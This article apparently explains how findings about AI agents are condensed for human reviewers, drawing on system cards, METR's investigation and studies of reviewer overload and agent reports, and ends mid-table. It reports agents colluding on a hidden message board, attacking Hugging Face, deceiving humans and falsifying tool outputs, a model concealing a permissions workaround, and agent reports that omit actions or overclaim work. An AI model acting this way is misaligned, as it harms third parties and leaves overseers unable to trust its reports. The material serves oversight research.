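# How to present interpretability and audit findings about AI systems to human reviewers without overloading them

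## What reviewers of an AI system are given to read

Reviewing an AI system means judging, from evidence that other people or AI systems have gathered, whether it is safe to train further, release or keep running. The system is usually a large language model, a program that produces text. Increasingly, it is an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands, search the web or edit files over many steps. Reviewers seldom watch the system at work and instead rely on logs, test scores, diagrams of the model's internal computation and long reports. Nobody can read all of that, so someone has to cut it down first. The three common ways to do this are summaries, layered views and detail suppression, which differ in what a reviewer can still find afterwards.

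### Who reviews, and what they have to decide

The people closest to the evidence work for the company that built the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the company's review process. Specialists in each kind of risk write up their findings, and colleagues comment. The material then goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's existing assessment of catastrophic risk. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and the company restricted it to a small number of partners. Anthropic says its risk assessments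 also inform whether and how to continue training.

Outside evaluators check the company's conclusions but usually have no vote on the release. The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the research nonprofit METR tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before it came out in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own assessment. But outside evidence can also be used to dispute the company's conclusions. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly 3 times. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the newest card, cites that estimate against Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed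 the company's threshold for automated research. The estimate concerns a different internal model, which the commentary treats as reasonably close in ability, so a reader has to judge how well it applies to Mythos 5.2.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants independent investigators to establish after an incident, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents took steps to deceive people and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

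Government institutes assess how capable models are in fields that bear on national security, such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. They mostly report pass rates, the share of attempts in which an agent solved the task, but these can mislead. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes hacking tests in which one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Such failures lower the pass rate without showing a lack of skill, and reviewers learn of them only from the transcripts.

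Company boards probably depend more than any other readers on somebody else's selection of the evidence. Directors must decide whether to accept management's judgement of the risk, typically from papers that management has prepared.

### The kinds of material

The basic record is the trace, or transcript. It typically contains the initial instruction, the agent's commentary, each tool call and what the tool returns. For example, a trace might open with a developer asking an agent to repair a failing test in a program that calculates invoices. The agent writes that it will look at the test first, calls a tool to open the file, gets the file's contents back, writes a sentence about what seems wrong, and continues like this for 300 steps. Some traces also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

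In an automated audit, one AI model puts the model under test through many invented situations, and another reads each transcript and scores it for unwanted behaviour. A reviewer may then see a table row with the agent's task (freeing up disk space), its score (8 out of 10 for destructive action) and a one-sentence explanation of the score. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's account of its automated behavioural audit starts on page 71 with the metrics, and the discussion of them follows about ten pages later.

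Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computation, give reviewers shorter items that are harder to interpret. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that a tool has isolated and that may correspond to a concept. A researcher or another AI model gives the feature a short label, such as "transgressive action" in the Mythos Preview card. A reviewer who sees that label beside a step in a trace knows that the pattern was active at that step, but still has to judge how well the label describes the pattern.

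In an attribution graph, the nodes are features, and the arrows show the estimated strength of each feature's influence on other features and on the final output. For a model completing the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph might have an arrow from a node labelled "Dallas" to one labelled "Texas", and another from "Texas" to the answer, "Austin". Graphs for longer outputs can have far more nodes than anyone could follow.

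The system card collects results from all of these. On page 127 of the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic discusses a case in which the model covered up a permissions workaround. To find it, a reader has to know, or guess from a six-page table of contents, to check whether the model ever hid what it had done.

### How much there is

That card has 245 numbered pages, and the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, has 319. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by someone who reads each of these documents when it comes out, says that readers have to skip parts of a document that long. Anthropic now condenses the material itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with an executive summary that gives each area of testing about a paragraph.

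The underlying traces are much longer. The AI Security Institute ran agents built on 9 models through 71 hacking tasks and got 6,390 samples, or ten attempts per model on each task. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. Transluce, which makes a transcript-analysis tool called Docent, said a single agent transcript could reach hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but that figure was out of date by the summer of 2026.

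In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens each.

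A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which takes roughly fifty hours to read at an ordinary pace. If every transcript had held only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than thirty working years to read them all.

### How METR's team chose what to read

OpenAI chose the transcripts for the team's first two visits. It picked about 285 by running a keyword search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. To check how complete this set was, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, even though the people who ran the search already knew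 what the incident was.

OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search for any transcript from the evaluation between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address. This found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 random messages, an AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Without the random samples, they would have had little basis for either estimate.

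The team had to filter the agents' message board separately. The part of the software cache where the agents left their messages contained about 20 million entries, and the team worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix the agents consistently put on messages. Most of these were fragments of files. After reassembly, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The team and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found that they did not look like intentional communication.

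The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. It went through the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For every stretch of transcript, it listed the most relevant entries, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5 with a reason. More AI agents then read the highest-rated entries along with random samples, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions. The three investigators read many board messages and selected transcript passages. AI agents had found most of the passages, OpenAI researchers had pointed out some, and the team had picked others at random.

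Even the condensed material was too long. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often did not present the most important findings prominently. In the final round, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps.

The team caught several kinds of errors. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one write-up it never clearly stated that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, which the team had review the same case, suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern.

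The original sweeps, including the one for deception, missed a whole category of behaviour in which agents falsified tool outputs in their own transcripts. The team came across it while following up on the deception results. A new sweep for tampering, with follow-up work, then found falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts. Those the team saw were small tests, easy to spot once someone was looking for them.

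Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. They also say that doing the work by hand in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of them half-seriously called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Their account is candid, but it covers only the errors they noticed, and they expect that more remain. The overall error rate is unknown because there is no hand-read version of the record to compare with theirs.

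### Three ways to cut a record down

The 300-step trace of the agent repairing the invoice program can show how the three methods differ. Suppose that at step 212 the agent finds it lacks permission to edit the file it needs. It changes the permission setting, makes the edit, and changes the setting back at step 215. It is up to the reviewer to judge whether this matters, but they can do so only if they know it happened.

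A **summary** is a shorter text or picture that stands in for the record. Here it might read, "The agent traced the failure to a rounding error in the tax calculation, corrected it, and confirmed that every test now passes." All of that can be true and still leave out the permission change. A reviewer who still has the trace could find the change there, but nothing in the summary gives them a reason to look.

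A **layered view**, which interface designers also call progressive disclosure, starts with an overview and shows more detail when the reader asks for it. The same trace becomes an outline with six headings. One of them, "Editing the tax calculation, steps 190 to 231", opens into a list of steps, and each step opens into its full text. The complete record is available, and the reviewer can reach step 212 in two clicks, but may never do so because the heading suggests routine work.

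**Detail suppression** means removing, hiding, dimming or ranking low whatever a rule or a model rates as irrelevant. A filter set to find changes to the program's code might keep ten of the 300 steps. The reviewer reads those ten in the agent's own words, which is an advantage over the summary. But the filter omits step 212, which changed a setting and no code. The filter's designer had already excluded such steps, perhaps without ever thinking about permissions. An activation threshold in a system card similarly leaves out features whose activity falls below some level.

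The methods differ in how much of the original the reader can still recover, and with how much effort. A reader loses far less when a step is dimmed than when it is deleted. The methods can overlap. A summary in which every sentence links to the steps behind it is close to a layered view, while an outline that omits a branch without notice suppresses detail. METR's team combined all three. Importance ratings hid most of the record, written analyses summarised the rest, and on the first visit the team also had AI agents build a tool for moving through transcripts, with notes marking the key events.

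The team's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI employees with access to the logs can look up the original text behind a paraphrase, but members of the public cannot.

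## What overload is and how it is measured

METR's team ended up with more pages of analysis than it could read. No one knows whether the extra pages led it to worse conclusions, because no one gave a similar team a shorter set and compared the results. From here on, "overload" means that more information makes a reader's judgement worse, or makes the reader work harder without improving their judgement. Showing overload therefore requires comparing readers who have less information with readers who have more, on the same task.

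### Length, difficulty and motivation

Length is a poor guide to overload. A reviewer who wants one test score can find it in a 319-page system card with a word search. Even a small amount of information can do harm. In one of the experiments below, people's judgement got worse when they were also shown a sum with three fixed numbers in it.

Difficulty is separate from overload, because some faults are hard to judge in any display. To judge whether the agent's permission change at step 212 of its 300-step trace matters, a reviewer has to know what the agent was allowed to do, and shortening the trace would not supply that knowledge. If reviewers misjudge the step equally often in the full trace and in a ten-step extract that contains it, the task is hard. If they catch it in the extract but miss it in the full trace, the other 290 steps overloaded them.

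Bored reviewers also miss things, whatever the display, so experimenters usually assign people to displays at random to spread keen and bored reviewers evenly. Even then, a dense page may itself cause people to give up. By the definition above, this still counts as overload, though the remedy might be different.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants used a statistical model's price predictions to help them estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for.

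In the main design, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. People saw a model that used either two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and they saw either the model's workings (a clear model) or only its prediction (a black box). The researchers put their hypotheses on record before collecting the data, a practice called pre-registration.

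Anyone could calculate the clear two-feature model's price by hand, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. The model does reasonably well on ordinary apartments but badly on small ones with many bathrooms. It prices a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment to see whether people would notice the problem and estimate a lower price.

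The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. They practised on ten apartments, whose real prices they then learned, and went on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The two unusual apartments always came last.

People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, and on average everyone would have done better by copying the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The published statistics imply that this effect was small, a gap of roughly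 $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers were spread).

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The gap reappeared, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the models predicted $1.1 million to $1.2 million. The clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction in either experiment, but the clear groups' estimates were further from the actual sale price in both. People who had no model came closer to that price than people who had one.

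### Why seeing the workings made correction less likely

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes that could have acted together. The first is overload. People who were looking at the model's numbers may have failed to notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. The second is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number people can already see. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they set their final price. Those with the clear two-feature model had guessed its prediction accurately, so their guess for the odd apartment was far too high. People with a black box guessed lower, seemingly because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

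In the third experiment, 1,000 new people priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then saw each prediction next to their own first estimate and could revise that estimate. Some were told the predictions came from a human expert, which made no significant difference. This time the clear and black-box groups corrected the model's mistakes about equally well. Pricing an apartment unaided makes a person look at it, which would counter overload, but it also replaces a high anchor with the person's own figure, so the result is consistent with either overload or anchoring as the cause.

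The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. For the unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The gap between the clear and black-box groups came back among people who didn't see the message, but the message eliminated the gap on the 726-square-foot apartment.

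| Experiment | People compared | What they did or saw before pricing | Gap on the three-bathroom apartment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | Gave their own estimate first | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no message | 397 | Saw the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with message | 403 | Saw the prediction and the message | 0.00 (not significant) |

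*Gaps calculated from the published test statistics. A positive gap means that people who saw the model's workings corrected its price less.*

The fourth experiment also included a more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For that apartment, the gap was 0.35 without the message and 0.16 with it. The 0.16 gap is not statistically significant, but with about 400 people, the experiment can't rule out that a modest effect remained despite the message.

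Anchoring on the displayed guess cannot fully explain the gap, because the gap returned when no guess was shown. The evidence for overload is less direct. The researchers did not measure effort or track where people looked, and the clear display in the fourth experiment held only one short sum. People may instead have found the visible arithmetic persuasive, since a price that adds up line by line can seem justified. The red message would have countered that effect too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with overload. The results count as overload in the sense used here, whatever the cause, because people who had more information judged worse.

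The message is an attractive remedy because it takes little effort, but the researchers could write it only because they already knew which apartments were unusual and how. Someone looking for an unforeseen kind of fault does not have that knowledge.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the fullest display, the clear model with eight features, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they strayed further from those predictions, and their own estimates were less accurate. According to the published statistics, the loss of accuracy was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second. The researchers looked for this effect only after the fourth experiment had made them suspect overload. It is reassuring that the two sets of data agree, but neither experiment was designed to test the idea.

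These experiments show that exposing a model's workings can make people worse at correcting it. The participants were lay people who were paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 to make quick estimates with the help of a linear model. Someone who reviews a frontier AI system may have years of training and several days for the task, so the experiments don't establish how often this happens to specialists or how large the effect would be.

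### Clinicians given more and more explanation

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first without help and then with an AI system that explained more at each stage. It began by giving only a suggested diagnosis. Later stages added a probability for each of the three diagnoses, then the estimated location of the tumour, and finally a version of the location that marked areas of high and low confidence. Each stage had ten images.

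With the bare suggestion, the clinicians were correct about 74% of the time. Adding the probabilities changed almost nothing. At each of the two stages with the most information, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than with the bare suggestion, though still higher than with no AI help. At the last stage, the clinicians also took longer and rated the suggestions as harder to understand.

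Overload would produce this pattern, and it appeared among people who knew the subject. The design is weak, however, because every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or a harder series of images could have lowered accuracy towards the end. With 28 people, a few poor performers would also noticeably affect the average.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports how demanding the same clinicians found the work. The clinicians answered two questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a five-point scale. Ratings of mental demand at every stage differed from those for the bare suggestion by less than 0.2 points, and none of the differences was significant. Stress rose by about 0.4 points when tumour locations first appeared, but at the fullest stage the rise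 was about half that and not significant. The researchers write in their discussion that the fullest display increased mental demand, but their results show a slight decrease.

Accuracy dropped, but the clinicians reported no extra mental effort. If the fuller displays caused the drop, asking the clinicians how hard they were working would not have revealed it. Reviewers who overlook something spend no effort on it, so they may finish feeling that the review went smoothly.

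### Time, spare attention and confidence

Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret without also measuring accuracy. A reviewer who takes longer may be confused or may be checking more carefully, and one who finishes early may have found the answer or given up. If two displays lead to equally good judgements but one takes ten minutes and the other twenty-five, the slower display overloads its readers in the milder sense of the definition.

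Researchers can also measure how much attention a task leaves over. They give people a second, simple job at the same time, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up more of the person's capacity. This method doesn't rely on people's own reports, but the second job adds to their load and may change how they do the main one.

Confidence ratings are most useful when the researcher knows which answers were right. A reviewer who is less sure when wrong can ask for help on the answers most likely to need it. In the first apartment experiment, people with the clear two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box, but they followed the predictions no more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in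 confidence. Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same, which is especially dangerous when people check an agent's work from a summary.

### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

Neither study shows exactly how people's judgement got worse. In the 2021 version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues define detecting and correcting a mistake as noticing that a prediction is inaccurate and giving a better one, but their only evidence of this was the final price each person gave. Someone who spotted the third bathroom and trusted the model anyway would look the same in the data as someone who never saw it. Similarly, the clinicians' overall accuracy does not show whether they were missing tumours or seeing tumours that were not there.

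To separate these possibilities, a study needs to give reviewers some items known to be faulty and some known to be sound, and ask them to flag the ones they think are faulty. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a hit rate of 100%.

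Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates. It assumes that every item looks suspicious to some degree and that the reviewer flags any item above a certain threshold. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If each group's suspiciousness follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

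d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so it measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of doubt before flagging an item, and a negative c means a little doubt is enough.

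The formulas follow from placing the centre of the sound items at 0, the centre of the faulty items at d′, and the threshold at t. The share of sound items above the threshold gives z(F) = −t, and the share of faulty items above it gives z(H) = d′ − t, so z(H) − z(F) = d′. The midpoint between the curves is d′/2, so the threshold's distance from it is c = t − d′/2, which equals −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

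Suppose a reviewer reads 200 short agent traces. In 100 of them the agent bypassed a permission, and the other 100 are sound. With a plain display, the reviewer flags 60 of the faulty traces and 10 of the sound ones. When the team adds a panel of feature labels beside each step, the reviewer flags 80 of the faulty traces and 26 of the sound ones. A team that counted only the faults caught would judge the panel a success and miss the 16 additional false alarms.

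For the plain display, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. For the display with the panel, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(26%) is −0.64, so d′ is 1.48 and c is −0.10. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.5, so the reviewer is no better at telling faulty traces from sound ones and just flags more of both. If false alarms had stayed at 10% while hits rose to 80%, d′ would have risen to 2.12, and the panel would have been worth including.

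The same change has a very different effect when faults are rare. Among 1,000 traces of which 20 are faulty, the reviewer would catch 12 faults and raise 98 false alarms with the plain display, compared with 16 faults and about 255 false alarms with the panel. Catching four more faults might well be worth about 157 more false alarms if each fault could be catastrophic. But the team could have gotten the same result with the plain display by asking the reviewer to flag traces more readily, without adding a panel to read.

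The method has practical limits. A hit rate of 100% or a false alarm rate of 0% makes z infinite, so researchers adjust extreme values slightly, and d′ then depends partly on the adjustment. If the two curves have different widths, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Most importantly, someone has to know which items are faulty. Auditors usually plant faults or use cases that investigators have already settled, but a reviewer's score on those may not hold for kinds of fault nobody thought to plant.

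### AI overseers and longer traces

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to AI overseers, language models that accept or reject another model's work. Five overseers judged restaurant recommendations for requests such as a French restaurant in Nashville that was good on budget, food and service. Each recommended restaurant either met every requirement or broke exactly one, such as by being too expensive. The overseers also saw customer reviews, which always included one that revealed the problem if there was one.

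The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its answer. Some versions had no account. Others had a four-step summary, or a detailed walk through each requirement. The longest version added a claim to have double-checked one requirement, which in the faulty cases was the one that the restaurant failed. The study produced 4,551 usable judgements over 19 tasks. These are the combined results for the half of the study in which the reviews did not show which restaurant they were about:

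| Account of the work | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Overseers given longer accounts still caught nearly every error, but they rejected much more sound work. Chen and colleagues conclude that the longer accounts made overseers more willing to reject work (a shift in criterion) without changing how well they told sound work from faulty work (sensitivity). The rise in false alarms is clear, but the claim about sensitivity is less secure because the hit rate had almost no room to rise. It went from 98.6% without an account to 100% with a detailed one, a difference of about four judgements in 285. If it had stayed at 98.6%, d′, the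 measure of sensitivity, would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.9.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the false alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the longest. For two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, the increases were small and could have been due to chance. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected good work as when it rightly accepted it (94.4 against 94.9 on a 100-point scale), so its confidence ratings would not have helped anyone find the mistakes.

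In the other half of the study, each review carried the name of the restaurant it described. With the longest account, the label cut Qwen's false alarms from 96% to 65%. A little more information improved the judgements, while a longer description of the assistant's diligence, which contained no new evidence, made them worse. Length does not explain the pattern well, since false alarms stopped rising between the detailed account and the longest one. Even with the labels, three of the five overseers rejected more sound work as the account grew.

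Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of the items are faulty, the detailed account is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

The study did not test people. The errors it used were easy to see, so it leaves open whether a long account could hide a subtle one. Participants in the apartment experiments made the opposite mistake, challenging the model less when they could see more of how it worked. A team that wants to know how a display affects human reviewers will therefore have to test it with them. The study's result applies more directly to AI models that screen material before people see it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR's team. If a screening model becomes too suspicious, it sends people more work that has nothing wrong with it, adding to the load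 it was meant to reduce.

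## What a summary of an AI system's behaviour leaves out

Reviewers often read a summary of an agent's work first, and many read nothing else. How well they judge the work depends partly on what the summary contains, and researchers can study a summary's contents without a human reader.

### Omission, commission and reframing

A summary can leave out something that happened (omission), report something that did not happen (commission), or describe true events as though the agent had followed its plan (reframing). A shortened version of the invoice repair shows the difference. The agent says at the start that it will run the tests to reproduce the failure, read the tax calculation and correct it. It then takes ten actions:

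| | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the failing test | Read |
| 2 | Opens the tax calculation | Read |
| 3 | Tries to edit the calculation but lacks permission | Write |
| 4 | Changes the file's permission setting | Execute |
| 5 | Corrects the rounding | Write |
| 6 | Restores the permission setting | Execute |
| 7 | Runs the tests, and one fails | Execute |
| 8 | Corrects a second line | Write |
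| 9 | Runs the tests, and all pass | Execute |
| 10 | Saves the changes to the project's history | Execute |

The agent reports, "I ran the tests, read through the tax calculation and corrected it." All of that is true, but the report omits the permission change. It also reframes the work, because a reader would assume that the agent reproduced the failure before touching the code. If the agent had never run the tests, the first claim would be false, which is an error of commission.

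### What 5,851 coding sessions contained

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for all three faults in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The collection holds 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

The researchers compared three records from each session. The plan (P) is what the agent said it would do, the log (L) is the list of tool calls that the software recorded, and the report (R) is the agent's final message. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the steps from the plan and the claims from the report. The researchers then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types, including reading, writing and executing commands.

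Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

In the invoice example, the three claims match three of the ten actions, so omission is 0.7.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that appear in both the plan and the log in the same order, with gaps allowed. |P| is the number of planned steps. The invoice plan was execute, read, write. The agent never read a file after executing a command, so only two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the right order, and divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

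The researchers' name for reframing is repair. Their index takes the share of the report that fits the plan and subtracts the share that fits the log:

Repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

The invoice report also lists the steps in the order execute, read, write. It fits the plan completely and the log by two-thirds, so its repair score, the difference between the two, is +0.33. A positive score means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work actually done.

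Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the report alone and asked it to list the types of action behind it. They scored each list with F1, which combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

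The omission rate and F1 score mostly reflect how short the reports are. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve price files" would count as a reference to one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report of that length on a session of that size has an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however well the agent chooses its claims. If all four claims were correct, its F1 would be 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14.

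The repair index had a median of zero and was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. It rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to track the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and looked more like the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it. Part of this correlation may come from the formulas, since both measures use the log. A log consisting almost entirely of one type of action would match both the plan and the report badly, which would raise both measures. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result, but the researchers report no adjustment for the variety of actions in the log.

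Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were unsupported by the log, but the measure did not hold up when they checked it by hand. Their pipeline, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge many of the claims, rated 35% of claims unsupported. The researchers then judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its verdicts, and accepted 36% of the claims, compared with the model's 67%. They rejected, for example, an agent's report that all tests passed, because the log showed only text searches through the test files. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35%. They also did not test human readers or agents outside coding.

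### Whether leaving out most of the work is a fault

A good summary omits nearly everything the system did. Suppose the invoice agent added the sentence "I opened the failing test first" to its summary. The omission score would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. It would fall by the same amount if the agent instead added "I temporarily changed a file's permission setting", though only this second sentence could affect a reviewer's decision. An omission matters if the missing material would have changed the reader's judgement, which the omission formula does not measure.

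Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich came nearest to this question by examining sessions in which the developer later changed or removed lines that the agent had written. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in those sessions, after adjustment for their length and the number of actions and claims. Their abstract says that neither omission nor recoverability depended on later correction, but omission did slightly, and they report a comparison of recoverability only with divergence. The small difference suggests that the amount a report leaves out is a weak indicator of whether the work needed fixing. It does not show that the omissions were harmless, because developers rewrite sound code for reasons of taste and may leave a fault in place because the report never mentioned it.

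Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the content of reports more directly in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They had an agent work through 37 software bugs in four stages, from investigation to an assessment of the remaining risk. A language model then wrote questions about failures, decisions, risks and progress, and the researchers kept 4,799 that could be at least partly answered from the full record. A model scored 52.0% on these questions when it read only the agent's reports and 92.7% when it had the full record. The agent scored 93.6% when asked directly, so its reports had left out information it had.

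The questions covered more than a supervisor would need to know, so the researchers had two models label a sample of 200 for relevance to a supervisor's decisions. One of the two had also written the questions and answered them as the reader. On the 125 questions that both labelled relevant, the reader scored 55% with only the reports and 91% with the full record, a gap nearly as wide as before. In one session, the agent noticed that its fix could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then returned on another device, but it did not convey this in its reports.

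Two people also examined a sample of the missing items. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the gap came from items the report mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from items it never mentioned. When Xu and colleagues added only a mention of an item to the report, scores did not improve. Adding the evidence behind the item raised scores by 19 percentage points over the mention alone. A report can therefore score well on the omission formula, which counts any mention, without giving the reader enough detail to answer a question about what happened.

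In an exploratory test, an AI supervisor wrote the agent's next instruction from either the reports alone or the reports plus one fact. Adding a fact changed the instruction more often, by 19 percentage points, when the reports had not already conveyed it. There was less evidence that the new instructions used the fact. This test came closer than the other experiments to measuring an effect on judgement, but all of them used models in place of people.

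### Claims to have done more than the record shows

An omission is more dangerous when the report also says that the work is complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files in which the researchers had planted defects. The files included program code, mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to that file, yet 774 of 1,140 runs left at least one file uncovered.

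| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files out and said so | 13% | 77% |
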